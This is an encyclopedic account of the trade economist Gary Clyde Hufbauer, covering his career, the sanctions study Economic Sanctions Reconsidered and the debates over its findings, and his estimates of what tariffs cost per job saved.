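# Gary Clyde Hufbauer: career and main works of a trade economist

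## Education, Treasury service, academic posts and co-authors

Gary Clyde Hufbauer is an American economist and lawyer who writes on international trade, investment and tax. He held two senior posts at the US Treasury in the 1970s and then spent most of his career at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank called the Institute for International Economics until 2006. Trade officials and scholars know him best for *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a study of when economic sanctions work. These are limits on trade, finance or aid that one government imposes or threatens in order to change another's conduct. *Prof. Dr. Gary Clyde Hufbauer, Ph.D*, a short profile from Drexel University, presents him almost entirely as an authority on sanctions. He has also estimated the dollar costs of trade barriers and the gains from trade agreements. In recent years he has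 assessed American industrial policy, including the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises US semiconductor manufacturing and research.

Hufbauer's page on IDEAS/RePEc, an online catalogue of economics research, lists 93 working papers, 43 articles and 33 books and briefing volumes. The catalogue ranks him in the top 5 per cent of its authors on several measures.

### Studies and early research

Hufbauer earned an AB from Harvard College, a PhD in economics from King's College, Cambridge, and a law degree from Georgetown University. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Dr. Gary Clyde Hufbauer* gives no years for these degrees and lists his jobs only from 1977. Fuller biographies go back only to 1974.

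In *The Impact of National Characteristics & Technology on the Commodity Composition* (1970), Hufbauer dated his Cambridge thesis to 1963 and gave two affiliations, the University of New Mexico and the Harvard Development Advisory Service. The service sent economists to advise governments abroad. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Price Harberger*, its staff rotated between Harvard and overseas assignments, and in 1973 it became the Harvard Institute for International Development. One of its projects aimed to build up the Pakistani government's planning commissions, according to the Crimson's *Faculty Will Aid Pakistani 5 Year Plan*.

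Hufbauer published three articles in *The Pakistan Development Review* in 1968 and 1969. One covered cereal consumption and prices in West Pakistan, and another covered consistency in development planning. The third, written with Nayyara Aziz and Asghar Ali, examined what it cost the country to earn foreign exchange by exporting cotton textiles and leather. The biographies do not mention Pakistan, but the articles and his Harvard affiliation make a posting there likely. It is unclear how long he held the New Mexico post. In the early 1970s he wrote about multinational companies, the prices of American machinery exports and, with B. W. Severn, the demolition of old buildings. In 1974 he and H. Balkhy published an article on the cost of redistributing income through trade policy, a subject he returned to for decades.

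The 1970 chapter is the most substantial of these early works. Traditional theory held that countries export the goods that make heavy use of whatever they have in abundance, capital or labour. During the 1960s economists proposed rival explanations based on technology, and each fitted the evidence for a few products or countries. Hufbauer tested seven theories on the same data, which covered 24 countries and 102 product groups for about 1965. Those countries supplied about 90 per cent of manufactured exports from the non-socialist world.

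Six of the theories link a trait of goods to an attribute of countries. For each theory, he scored every product group on the trait and averaged the scores over a country's exports, weighting each group by its share of those exports. He then compared the ranking of countries on this average with their ranking on the attribute. A coefficient of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

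| Theory | Trait of the exported goods | Attribute of the country | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor proportions | Capital per worker | Capital per manufacturing worker | 0.70 |
| Human skills | Share of professional and technical staff | Same share in the whole workforce | 0.70 |
| Scale economies | Gain in output per worker in larger plants | Total manufacturing output | 0.63 |
| Stage of production | Distance from the final consumer | GDP per head | 0.82 |
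| Technological gap | Date the product entered US export lists | GDP per head | 0.70 |
| Product cycle | Spread of unit prices across US export markets | GDP per head | 0.72 |

All six theories passed, but he wrote that he would have preferred to pour "academic hot oil" on two or three of them.

This is partly because the national attributes are nearly interchangeable. Rich countries have more capital and more skilled workers, and the rankings by GDP per head and by capital per worker correlate at 0.95, so testing against one is close to testing against the other. The traits of the goods overlap much less. The average correlation between them is only 0.30 across products, though it rises to 0.68 across countries' export averages. Hufbauer inferred that trade favours goods that suit a country in several ways at once, so no single theory could explain the whole pattern. He sorted the theories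 into two groups of about equal strength, which he called "neofactor proportions", based on physical capital and skilled labour, and "neotechnology", based on large-scale production, new products and product differentiation.

The seventh theory came from the economist S. B. Linder, who saw trade in manufactures as an extension of the home market. On this view a country's exports should best match the imports of countries at a similar income level, whereas traditional theory predicts the worst match there. Hufbauer wrote each country's exports and imports as lists of product shares, x and m, and measured the overlap between one country's exports and another's imports by the cosine of the two lists:

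cos = Σ xₙmₙ / √(Σ xₙ² × Σ mₙ²)

Identical lists give 1 and lists with no product in common give 0. The results supported neither side. The overlap rose with either country's income, and faster with the exporter's, because richer countries buy and especially sell a wider range of goods.

Hufbauer acknowledged that the data were rough. Nearly all the product traits came from American figures. He had left out countries with small manufactured exports and those that specialised in resource-heavy goods, and he conceded that this choice favoured the theories. He called the dates at which products entered trade the least satisfactory statistic in the paper. The economist Charles Kindleberger had pointed out that 16 of the 24 national averages fell in 1946 and 1947, so they vary too little to explain much. The chapter therefore does very little to rank the theories, but it was a useful check on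 claims that had rested on a handful of products. The catalogue EconPapers lists 87 citations of it.

### The Treasury, 1974 to 1979

Hufbauer directed the Treasury's international tax staff from 1974 to 1976 and was deputy assistant secretary for international trade and investment policy from 1977 to 1979, according to ProMarket's *Gary Clyde Hufbauer*.

In the tax post, Hufbauer dealt with how the United States taxed income that American companies earned abroad. The two most important rules were deferral and the foreign tax credit. Under deferral, a company owed no US tax on a foreign subsidiary's profits until the subsidiary paid them out to its parent. The credit let the company subtract foreign income tax from its US tax bill, up to the US tax due on the foreign income.

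Because of that ceiling, the way a multinational divided its research costs between domestic and foreign income affected how much foreign tax it could credit. In December 1975 the Economic Policy Board (1975), President Ford's economic coordinating group, received a task force report on how to divide those costs. Suppose a company earns $100 abroad and pays $50 of foreign tax on it, and the US rate is also 50 per cent. The credit wipes out the US tax on that income. If the Treasury then assigns $20 of the company's American research costs to its foreign income, that income falls to $80 for US purposes, the ceiling falls to $40, and the company loses $10 of credit. The task force estimated that the draft rules would have cost companies $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion in credits in 1974, mostly in high-technology industries. Some firms warned that they would move research abroad. Without such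 rules, however, foreign governments could raise their own taxes at the expense of the US Treasury. Hufbauer's part in this dispute is not clear, but it arose in his field while he ran the tax staff.

*Taxing Boycotts and Bribes* (Hufbauer and Taylor, 1977) described how Congress used the tax code against companies that joined the Arab League's boycott of Israel or bribed foreign officials. J. G. Taylor was a Treasury economist who had worked on the same tax staff as Hufbauer. The boycott dated from 1946, but Arab governments enforced it seriously only after the oil price rose from $3.00 to $11.65 a barrel between October 1973 and January 1974. Under the Tax Reform Act of 1976, a company that agreed to take part lost a share of its tax deferral, foreign tax credit and a tax break for exporters. That share was its boycott-related sales, purchases and payroll divided by its total foreign sales,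 purchases and payroll. The company could instead identify the income and taxes that came from the boycott and lose only the benefits attached to those.

The Treasury had opposed the measure. Its officials thought that existing export, antitrust and civil rights laws suited the problem better, that Arab governments were unlikely to change course, and that the tax authorities would face a heavy burden. They also worried about lost business. Hufbauer and Taylor noted that the United States supplied only about $8 billion of the $60 billion in goods that Arab countries imported in 1976, and that European and Japanese firms stood ready to take new contracts. Congress passed the measure anyway, and in October 1976 Ford endorsed it in a televised debate with Jimmy Carter, which surprised officials who had lobbied Congress against it. The Treasury had to write the guidelines. It issued two sets in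 late 1976 and replaced them in August 1977 under the new administration. Hufbauer had therefore encountered two standard problems of sanctions, doubtful leverage and rival suppliers, several years before he researched them.

In his second post he was responsible for trade and investment policy during the Tokyo Round, according to The Globalist's *Gary Hufbauer*. These world trade negotiations, held from 1973 to 1979, produced tariff cuts and new rules on subsidies. The biographies do not specify which parts of the talks he handled, and they do not mention any work on export credits. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Press releases* (1977) show his colleague C. Fred Bergsten as assistant secretary for international affairs in November 1977. Four years later Bergsten founded the think tank that Hufbauer joined.

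The Globalist and the World Economic Forum's *Gary C. Hufbauer* date Hufbauer's departure from the Treasury to 1980. But 1979 has better support, because the more detailed chronologies agree on it and place the start of his next job in that year.

### Georgetown and the Peterson Institute

Hufbauer was deputy director of the International Law Institute at Georgetown University from 1979 to 1981. He then spent four years as a senior fellow at Bergsten's new institute, now the Peterson Institute, and returned to Georgetown in 1985 as Marcus Wallenberg Professor of International Finance Diplomacy. In 1992 he went back to the Peterson Institute as Reginald Jones Senior Fellow and held that title until January 2018. The Daily Economy's *Gary Hufbauer* dates his arrival at the Institute to 1985, after the Georgetown professorship, but 1981 is the safer date because ProMarket and the U.S.-China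 Economic and Security Review Commission both date the start of that professorship to 1985.

The one interruption was Hufbauer's time as director of studies at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy organisation in New York. Most accounts date it to 1996–1998, but The Globalist gives June 1997 to September 1998. He has been a nonresident senior fellow of the Peterson Institute since January 2018 and has continued to publish. His most recent work listed in IDEAS/RePEc is a 2025 briefing on the CHIPS Act, written with Megan Hogan.

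Tax remained a second speciality throughout his career. While at the Institute, he testified at the Senate Finance Committee's *Foreign Tax Issues* hearing and wrote books on corporate tax reform (2005, with Paul Grieco) and the US taxation of foreign income (2007, with Ariel Assa).

The form of Hufbauer's work owes much to how the Institute operates. It is a nonprofit with a staff of about 60, where senior fellows lead the research and often write with younger research staff. These co-authors tend to work with Hufbauer for a few years before others replace them. Ben Goodrich wrote with him on steel from 2001 to 2003, Zhiyao (Lucy) Lu on tax and digital trade from 2016 to 2019, and Hogan on trade and semiconductors from 2021. The usual product is the policy brief, a short paper on a decision a government has just made or is about to make. About 70 of the 93 working papers in his catalogue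 entry are policy briefs, and many have titles that state their conclusion, such as "Buy American: Bad for Jobs, Worse for Reputation" (2009).

Foundations, companies and individuals fund the Institute. Companies may have a stake in trade policy, so readers can fairly ask how the numbers in a brief were calculated, though the funding alone is not a reason to think them wrong.

### Schott, Elliott and Jung

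Jeffrey Schott is one of Hufbauer's three most important co-authors on sanctions, trade and industrial policy. Schott worked at the Treasury from 1974 to 1982, throughout Hufbauer's time there, and joined the Institute in 1983. Besides the sanctions study, the two wrote *NAFTA Revisited* (2005), on the North American Free Trade Agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. They also wrote a series of papers on the Doha Round of world trade talks between 2006 and 2010. Their later work covered rules that force companies to buy local inputs (2013), the crisis in the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system (2018) and the European Union's carbon charge on imports (2021 and 2022).

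Kimberly Ann Elliott joined the Institute in 1982, a year before Schott, and is the third author of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. She and Hufbauer also wrote *Measuring the Costs of Protection in the United States* (1994), the source of many of the figures for what trade barriers cost American buyers. In 1997, with Tess Cyrus and Elizabeth Winston, they estimated how American sanctions affected US trade, jobs and wages. Their article on the sanctions of the 1990s appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 1999.

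Euijin Jung and Hufbauer first published a paper together in 2015, a study of international plans to raise taxes on multinationals. They then wrote about the US–EU agreement on data privacy (2016) and the renegotiation of NAFTA (2017 and 2018). In 2020 they published "What's new in economic sanctions?", on Hufbauer's best-known subject, in the *European Economic Review*, and in 2021 they published a review that graded fifty years of American industrial policy.

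## Economic Sanctions Reconsidered: the study with Schott and Elliott

In the early 1980s most scholars thought economic sanctions seldom achieved anything. Much of their evidence came from a few famous failures, such as the League of Nations' measures against Italy in 1935 and the US embargo of Cuba. Hufbauer and Schott had helped design sanctions at the Treasury and thought governments used them haphazardly. In 1982 they began collecting cases, with Elliott's help, to find out how often and under what conditions sanctions work.

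Their first monograph, *Economic Sanctions in Support of Foreign Policy Goals* (1983), put the success rate of sanctions at about a third. It also gave policymakers "nine commandments". According to the preface of Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige reportedly kept them on an index card for cabinet debates.

The 2007 book was the third edition of Economic Sanctions Reconsidered. The first edition appeared in 1985, as Americans argued over sanctions against South Africa, and covered 103 episodes. The second, in 1990, covered 116. Barbara Oegg, a former research associate at the Institute, joined as an author for the third. It contains 174 case studies, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat of sanctions against Ecuador in 2000. Some cases have several targets, goals or phases, so they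 yield 204 observations, including three for Cuba.

Hufbauer and his colleagues call the country that imposes sanctions the "sender" and the country it aims them at the "target". They count only sanctions with political aims, which rules out ordinary trade and tax negotiations. They leave out most controls on arms sales. They acknowledge that they probably missed many disputes between smaller powers, which are often poorly documented in English, and threats that governments made in private.

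### The success score

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* gives each episode two marks from 1 to 4. The first rates the policy result: 1 for failure, 2 for an unclear but possibly positive outcome, 3 if the sender partly achieved its goals and 4 if it largely or entirely achieved them. The second rates the contribution of sanctions: 1 if they did harm, 2 if they did little or nothing, 3 if they helped substantially and 4 if they were decisive. The success score is the product of the two marks, and 9 or more counts as success.

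A case counts as a success only if it scores at least 3 on both scales, because any pair that includes a 1 or a 2 has a product of at most 8. If the sender gets part of what it wanted and sanctions helped substantially, the score is 3 × 3 = 9, a success. If the sender gets everything it wanted but sanctions did little, the score is 4 × 2 = 8, a failure.

In South Africa, apartheid ended (4) and sanctions contributed substantially (3), so the case scores 12 (4 × 3). In Haiti, the military ruler, Raul Cédras, lost power (4), but Hufbauer and colleagues judged that sanctions had made matters worse by driving desperate migrants towards the United States (1). Haiti therefore scores 4 and counts as a failure of sanctions, even though the sender achieved its goal. Senders at least partly achieved their goals in 54 per cent of episodes, but only 34 per cent count as successes.

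Both marks are judgements, and the team relied heavily on what earlier scholars had concluded about each case. In *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts*, the political scientist Bruce Jentleson (2000) called the evidence behind the marks limited, unsystematic, often selective and mostly second-hand. This is a serious weakness, because moving one mark from 2 to 3 can reclassify a case from a failure to a success.

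### What the 2007 edition found

Sanctions succeeded in 70 of the study's 204 observations. The success rate was much higher for modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, than for any other kind.

| Goal of the sender | Successes | Success rate | Average cost to target, successes (% of GNP) | Average cost to target, failures (% of GNP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 22 of 43 | 51% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
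| Regime change or democratisation | 25 of 80 | 31% | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 of 19 | 21% | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Weakening a military power | 9 of 29 | 31% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Other major policy change | 10 of 33 | 30% | 5.5 | 0.7 |
| All | 70 of 204 | 34% | 3.3 | 1.6 |

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* excludes Iraq from its average cost figures because Iraq's losses were large enough to distort them. In the other cases, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of GNP, which is about twice as much as failed ones but still a modest loss.

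Sanctions also worked better against friends, succeeding in 46 per cent of cases where sender and target had been on cordial terms and 19 per cent where they had been antagonists. Friends usually trade more with the sender, receive more aid from it and have a relationship to protect. An enemy also has reason to fear that one concession will invite further demands. Democracies gave way in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for autocracies.

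These factors overlap, so simple comparisons can mislead. Appendix A, whose principal author was the economist Dean DeRosa, therefore uses a logit regression. If p is the chance of success, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a feature of the case and each b measures its effect with the others held constant. DeRosa used 184 observations. He dropped bare threats, the Iraq observations and a few cases with missing data.

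In his basic version, four features raised the odds of success: a modest goal, a higher cost to the target, a more democratic target and warmer earlier relations, though the evidence for the last was weaker. A modest goal multiplied the odds by about four, which would raise a 20 per cent chance of success to about 50 per cent. Each additional 1 per cent of GNP in costs multiplied the odds by about 1.2, which would raise the same chance to only 23 per cent. International cooperation, accompanying military action and outside help for the target had no reliable effect.

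DeRosa ran nine versions of the model, with different measures of success and different controls. Only the cost to the target was statistically significant in every one. A modest goal, for example, was no longer significant when he tried to predict the policy result alone. The models also fit poorly, scoring between 0.09 and 0.24 on a scale where 0 means that the factors add nothing and 1 means a perfect fit. Hufbauer and his colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably predict which sanctions will work.

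### The advice to governments

By 2007 the authors had reduced the nine commandments to seven and renamed them "recommendations", a less insistent word that they thought suited the evidence better. The best known is "Slam the hammer, don't turn the screw", which means that a sender should impose its harshest measures at once, because gradual pressure gives the target time to find new suppliers and allies and to rally its public.

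The evidence for this is weaker than the slogan suggests. Successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failures 8.4. But an episode usually ends when the target gives way, so successes would tend to be shorter even if speed made no difference. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott note that cause and effect run both ways. The figures on cost are better support for harsh sanctions, but they do not show that harsh sanctions work better when imposed all at once. The advice is also hard to follow when the goal is ambitious, because the sender then usually needs partners, who take time to persuade.

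Hufbauer repeated the advice in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, an essay for the online forum Cato Unbound that extended the count to 224 episodes up to 2014. In a reply, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that sanctions are far more likely to work as a threat than after they begin. If so, a sender that imposes them immediately gives up its best chance of a settlement. Threats that succeed without publicity are also the most likely to be missing from the data, so the true success rate may be higher than one third.

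The essay also shows how far the United States has lost the ability to succeed alone. Its unilateral sanctions succeeded in 10 of 19 cases from 1914 to 1969, or 53 per cent, but in only 11 of 54 from 1970 to 2014, or 20 per cent. The rate for all senders barely changed, from 37 to 33 per cent. For the hardest goals, which here exclude regime change, the later figure was 15 of 53, or 28 per cent. (The essay's text gives 22 per cent, which does not match its own table.)

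The ten early unilateral successes date from 1945 to 1969, when the United States was the main source of aid to poor countries and sometimes the only supplier of important goods. Hufbauer and colleagues attribute the later decline mainly to the recovery of Europe and Japan, which gave targets other places to buy, sell and borrow. They add that Washington often put the Cold War first. For instance, it eased its sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear programme after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

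### The Iraq forecast

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United Nations imposed an almost complete embargo within days. That December, while Congress was deciding between sanctions and war, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott published an article in The Washington Post subtitled "Why the Sanctions on Iraq Will Work". Hufbauer and Schott also told a congressional committee that sanctions would probably force Iraq out of Kuwait but, judging by past cases, would take one to two years to do so. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, accepted their assessment but opposed relying on sanctions for other reasons. Senators cited the new edition of the book in their debate.

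The forecast was bolder than the study's past cases alone would justify, since in the 1990 edition sanctions had achieved major policy changes in only 5 of 20 cases. It was optimistic because few targets had ever faced such heavy costs or such a broad coalition. Patrick Clawson (1990) was among the doubters. In *Iraq's Economic and Military Vulnerabilities*, he wrote that nobody could count on an economic crisis to drive Saddam Hussein out of Kuwait, and that Iraq had good prospects of holding out through the end of 1991. The two views differed more on whether Hussein would give way at all than on timing.

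The war began in January 1991, after five months of sanctions, and left both forecasts untested. The embargo continued until 2003, at a cost that the 2007 edition puts at 54 per cent of Iraq's GNP, and Hussein stayed in power until the invasion that year. His survival shows that an autocrat can withstand enormous economic losses, but it does not settle whether sanctions would have made him leave Kuwait, which would have been a much smaller loss to him than giving up power. The 2007 edition also credits the later sanctions with helping to find and destroy Iraq's weapons of mass destruction and to keep it from acquiring more.

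### Pape's attack and Elliott's reply

Robert Pape, a political scientist then at Dartmouth College, made the best-known attack on the study. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) he re-examined the 40 successes that the second edition had claimed among 115 cases. (Iraq, the 116th, was too recent for the statistics.) He wanted to know whether sanctions could replace military force, so he set a strict test. Sanctions succeeded only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after they were threatened or imposed, and no other explanation for the concession was more credible.

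Only 5 of the 40 cases passed this test. Pape found that force had decided the outcome in 18: military defeat in six, the threat of superior force in seven, and foreign-backed coups or assassinations in five. He found no meaningful concession in another eight. He reclassified six as trade disputes, in which governments bargain over wealth rather than political aims, and judged three indeterminate. Five successes in 115 cases is a rate of about 4 per cent.

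Some of Pape's examples are damaging to the study. It credited sanctions with making Greece withdraw from Bulgaria in 1925, but Pape pointed out that the League of Nations had rejected sanctions and sent warships instead. The 2007 edition still lists Greece among the League's successes. The Indian army conquered the princely state of Hyderabad in four days in 1948, so India's blockade explains little of the outcome. In 1977 Brazil cancelled its military aid agreement with the United States before Washington could use the aid to press it on human rights.

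Elliott replied in *The Sanctions Glass* (1998) that Pape had mistaken the study's purpose by asking whether sanctions caused the outcome, when she and her co-authors had asked whether sanctions contributed to it. Pape defended all his original findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998).

The two standards differ most clearly on Rhodesia. The United Nations imposed sanctions on its white minority government in 1965, and white rule ended in 1979. Pape argued that the economy coped well for ten years, until guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid. Under his test, the war explains the result, but sanctions could still score a 3 under Elliott's if they made the war substantially harder for the government to sustain.

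Elliott is right about the definition, which she, Hufbauer and Schott had stated openly. But her point applies only to the 18 cases about force, not to the eight in which Pape found no concession or the six that he called trade disputes. If she is right about all 18 and he is right about the rest, 23 of the 115 cases were successes, or 20 per cent. That figure is generous to her, since a case like Greece fails by either standard.

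Pape's 4 per cent is not a fair estimate either. He rechecked the successes but not the failures, some of which may also have been trade disputes or acts of war that do not belong in the total. Jentleson, who found some of Pape's criticisms stronger than others, thought cases wrongly counted as failures were a bigger problem than cases wrongly counted as successes. Sanctions may have had their intended effect while the rest of a policy failed, or they may have failed only because the sender used them badly.

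Pape did establish that a government cannot use the one-third success rate to judge how often sanctions would work without force. Hufbauer and his coauthors came close to accepting this in 2007, when they wrote that sanctions seldom achieve even part of a major goal unless the sender uses or threatens force.

David Baldwin pointed out in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* that a success rate alone cannot show whether a government should use sanctions, because that also depends on what they cost and how the alternatives compare. A cheap measure that works one time in five may be a better choice than a war that works more often. Neither the study nor Pape made such comparisons.

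### Drury and the dispute over multiplication

Other critics accepted the data but questioned the statistics. The early editions relied mostly on simple averages. In *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, A. Cooper Drury (1998) reanalysed the data with an ordered logit, a regression for outcomes that fall into ranked categories. Drury found that most of the relationships behind the policy advice were statistically insignificant.

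Drury found support for two pieces of the book's advice only under certain conditions. The second edition had linked international cooperation to the failure of sanctions, but Drury found this link only where no international organisation was involved. Outside help for the target undermined sanctions only if the target had depended on the sender for its imports.

The third edition partly conceded the first point. In its larger set of cases, the average level of cooperation was the same in successes and failures. But when DeRosa tested whether the backing of an international organisation makes cooperation more effective, he found no significant effect. His appendix still supports Drury's broader complaint, since most of the other factors it tests are also insignificant.

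Other critics objected to the success score itself. Jaleh Dashti-Gibson, Patricia Davis and Benjamin Radcliff argued in 1997 that there was no good reason to multiply the policy result by the contribution of sanctions. A regression is meant to estimate what sanctions contributed, but the score already included the researchers' own estimate of that contribution.

In a box in Appendix A, Hufbauer and colleagues replied that officials ask both whether they can get what they want and whether sanctions will achieve it. They kept the combined score but also ran every regression on each of its two components separately. This was a good response because it lets readers see which findings depend on the combined score. The effect of cost does not depend on it, but the effect of a modest goal appears only when the measure includes the authors' own judgement of the sanctions' contribution.

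Multiplying the two scores matters less than the dispute suggests, because counting products of 9 or more is the same as requiring at least 3 on both scales. The bigger problem is that the same people judged how much sanctions had contributed and then looked for patterns in those judgements.

### Newer evidence

Later researchers have used the data to test factors that the original team measured only roughly. In his reply on Cato Unbound, the political scientist Bryan Early examined nearly a hundred cases of US sanctions between 1950 and 2002, looking for third countries that sharply increased their trade with the target after sanctions began. Support from even one such country made sanctions 30 per cent less likely to succeed in a given year. DeRosa had found no reliable effect of outside help, but he had recorded only whether the target received aid, not whether other countries replaced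 the lost trade.

In 2020 Hufbauer returned to the subject with Jung in "What's new in economic sanctions?". Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues published an article in the same journal that year on the Global Sanctions Data Base, which covers 1950 to 2016. They found that the success rate of sanctions rose until 1995 and then fell. Their data exclude threats that did not lead to sanctions, so the rates are not directly comparable with Hufbauer's.

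Later events have also made some of Hufbauer's own grades outdated. In his essay he provisionally marked the sanctions on Iran and Russia as "marginal" failures. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme the following year, although the United States left that agreement in 2018. On Russia, he noted that Vladimir Putin had taken Crimea but had not tried to take all of Ukraine. Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024) likewise conclude that the 2014 sanctions failed to reverse the annexation but probably helped to stop a further advance that year. Any such restraint ended with the full invasion of 2022. An episode's score can therefore change a good deal if it is judged a few years later.

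The war in Ukraine fits the study's finding that sanctions rarely make a hostile autocracy give way on a major issue. According to an analysis from Tufts University, Western sanctions and Russia's countersanctions have both imposed heavy costs without producing political concessions, though the Western measures also help to enforce the norm against conquest. In *Back & Forth 3*, a debate with Luck and Palazzi, Nick Kumleben draws on the past thirty years to argue that sanctions are a limited tool and fail without the support of partner countries. Hufbauer and his colleagues would agree about major goals, where successful sanctions involved more cooperation than failed ones, but not about modest goals.

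No newer figure has replaced theirs in public discussion. An interview in the NZ Herald still gives one third as the standard success rate for sanctions, then includes Pape's objection that insurgencies or military threats often caused the result.

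## What trade barriers cost and what trade agreements bring

Most trade barriers, unlike sanctions, exist to protect domestic producers. Since the 1970s, Hufbauer has studied the cost of this protection. His best-known measure is the cost per job saved, which is a barrier's yearly cost to buyers divided by the number of jobs it preserves in the protected industry. He has also estimated what the United States gained from freer trade, first from NAFTA and later from all the growth in its trade since 1950.

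### How the measure works

The measure builds on the standard textbook analysis of tariffs. A tariff raises the price of imports, which lets domestic producers charge more too, so buyers pay more for both.

Suppose Americans buy 100 million shirts a year at $10 each, and American factories make 40 million of them. A $2 tariff raises the price of every shirt to $12. Buyers cut their purchases to 90 million, domestic output rises to 50 million, and imports fall from 60 million to 40 million. Buyers lose $2 on each of the 90 million shirts they still buy, plus $10 million for the shirts they go without, for a total of $190 million. Of that, domestic producers gain $90 million, the Treasury collects $80 million, and the remaining $20 million is wasted.

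If the extra output keeps 1,000 people in work, the cost per job saved is $190,000. The net cost to the country is only $20,000 per job, because the rest of the money stays in the United States. A quota of 40 million imported shirts would raise the price just as much, but foreign exporters could collect the $80 million that a tariff would have brought the Treasury. Economists call this money a quota rent. Losing it to foreign exporters would raise the net cost to $100,000 per job.

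In *Measuring the Costs of Protection in the United States* (1994), Hufbauer and Elliott estimated that the tariffs and quotas in force in 1990 cost American consumers about $70 billion, more than 1 per cent of GDP. They put the net loss to the country at $11 billion. Foreign producers captured perhaps 70 per cent of that loss as quota rents, which means that much of it came from using quotas instead of tariffs.

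Protection for textiles and apparel alone cost consumers $24 billion, more than a third of the total. The Multifiber Arrangement, an international agreement, allowed rich countries to limit these imports by quota. Special protection for other industries cost consumers $6 billion, down from $15 billion in 1984.

Across the specially protected industries, each job saved cost consumers an average of $170,000 a year, more than six times what a manufacturing worker earned in pay and benefits. The net cost per job was about $54,000. Hufbauer and Elliott pointed out that even this was far more than the most generous programme of income support, retraining and relocation cost per worker.

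The net figure is the fairer basis for judging a policy, because the gross figure includes money that only moves from American buyers to American firms. In Hufbauer's later work, however, the gross figure made headlines.

### Tires from China

In September 2009 President Obama imposed an additional 35 per cent tariff on tires from China, which fell to 30 and then 25 per cent over the next two years. He said in his 2012 State of the Union address that more than a thousand Americans were working because of the tariff. Hufbauer and Lowry calculated the cost of those jobs in *US Tire Tariffs* (2012).

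They began with the average customs value of imported tires before and after the tariff. Chinese tires rose from about $31 to $39, according to CNN's *Obama got tough on China. It cost U.S. jobs and raised prices* (2017). Imports of Chinese car tires fell from 13 million to 5.6 million in a single quarter, but producers in countries such as Mexico, Indonesia and Thailand filled the gap and charged more. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2012), imported tires cost about $800 million more a year.

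Sales of American-made tires rose by $590 million a year after the tariff. According to the trade journalist Bruce Davis, Hufbauer and Lowry attributed half of this increase, $295 million, to the tariff and the rest to other causes, such as more expensive raw materials. This brought the total cost to buyers to about $1.1 billion in 2011.

Employment in the industry grew from 50,800 in September 2009 to 52,000 two years later. Hufbauer and Lowry credited the tariff with all 1,200 jobs, which they considered a maximum:

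$1.1 billion ÷ 1,200 jobs ≈ $917,000 per job

Hufbauer and Lowry rounded the cost to buyers to "at least $900,000" per job. A tire builder earned $40,070 a year, so the 1,200 workers received about $48 million, or 4 per cent of the extra money buyers paid. Most of the rest went to tire companies, mainly foreign ones. Hufbauer and Lowry also estimated that households spent more on tires and so cut other purchases, which eliminated about 3,700 retail jobs. China retaliated with tariffs on American chicken parts, and exporters lost $1 billion in sales.

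Hufbauer was wrong when he told CNN in January 2017 that nobody had contested any of this in the four years since he published it. Davis had reported in 2012 that the United Steelworkers union faulted the study for neglecting the full rise in raw material costs, the shift to larger and more expensive tires, new investment in American factories and the jobs that each factory job supports elsewhere. In December 2016 the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a left-leaning Washington think tank, raised further objections in *Do Tariffs Never Protect Jobs?* The center argued that American employment might have fallen steeply without the tariff, because Chinese tire imports had been growing at close to 100 per cent a year before it, and that the study ignored what the government could do with the tariff revenue.

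The objection about import growth is sound, because a count of jobs before and after the tariff cannot show what would have happened without it. But later evidence suggests that 1,200 was too many. The economists Chung, Lee and Osang studied the tariff's effects in *Did China Tire Safeguard Save U.S. Workers?* (2015). VoxChina's *The Impact of the China Tire Safeguard* summarises their finding that the tariff had no effect on total employment or average wages, because multinational tire companies supplied the American market from other countries. American tire prices rose by up to 10 per cent, compared with the 3.2 per cent that Hufbauer and Lowry had estimated.

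The conclusion does not depend on the exact numbers. At a cost of $1.1 billion, the tariff would have had to save about 27,000 jobs, more than half of the industry's jobs, to bring the cost per job down to a tire builder's pay.

### The 2018 steel tariffs

President Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on imported steel in March 2018, citing national security. That December Hufbauer and Jung estimated that it had raised steel prices by nearly 9 per cent and created 8,700 jobs in the industry. They put the cost to steel users at $5.6 billion, or about $650,000 per job, and the increase in steel firms' pre-tax earnings at $2.4 billion, or about $270,000 per job (Conversable Economist, 2019).

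By May 2019 Hufbauer had raised his estimate of the cost to more than $900,000 per job. Outside the Beltway's *Trump's Steel And Aluminum Tariffs Are A Failure* quotes a Washington Post report that put the yearly cost at $11.5 billion. At $900,000 per job, that is about 12,800 jobs, close to the 12,700 that supporters of the tariffs claimed for steel and aluminium together. But Fox Business' *Trump's steel tariffs cost US consumers close to $900,000 per job* pairs the new figure with the old count of 8,700 jobs, which would imply $1.3 million per job. It is therefore unclear from the published accounts which job count he used.

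Later evidence points to smaller effects on both prices and jobs. The U.S. International Trade Commission, a federal fact-finding agency, estimated in *Certain Effects of Section 232 and 301 Tariffs Reduced Imports* (2023) that the tariffs raised steel prices by an average of 2.4 per cent from 2018 to 2021. This is about a quarter of Hufbauer and Jung's estimate, although theirs covered only the first year. Steelmakers had added 1,800 jobs by November 2019, according to PBS. The cost per job could still be very high, because the lower total cost would be divided among fewer jobs.

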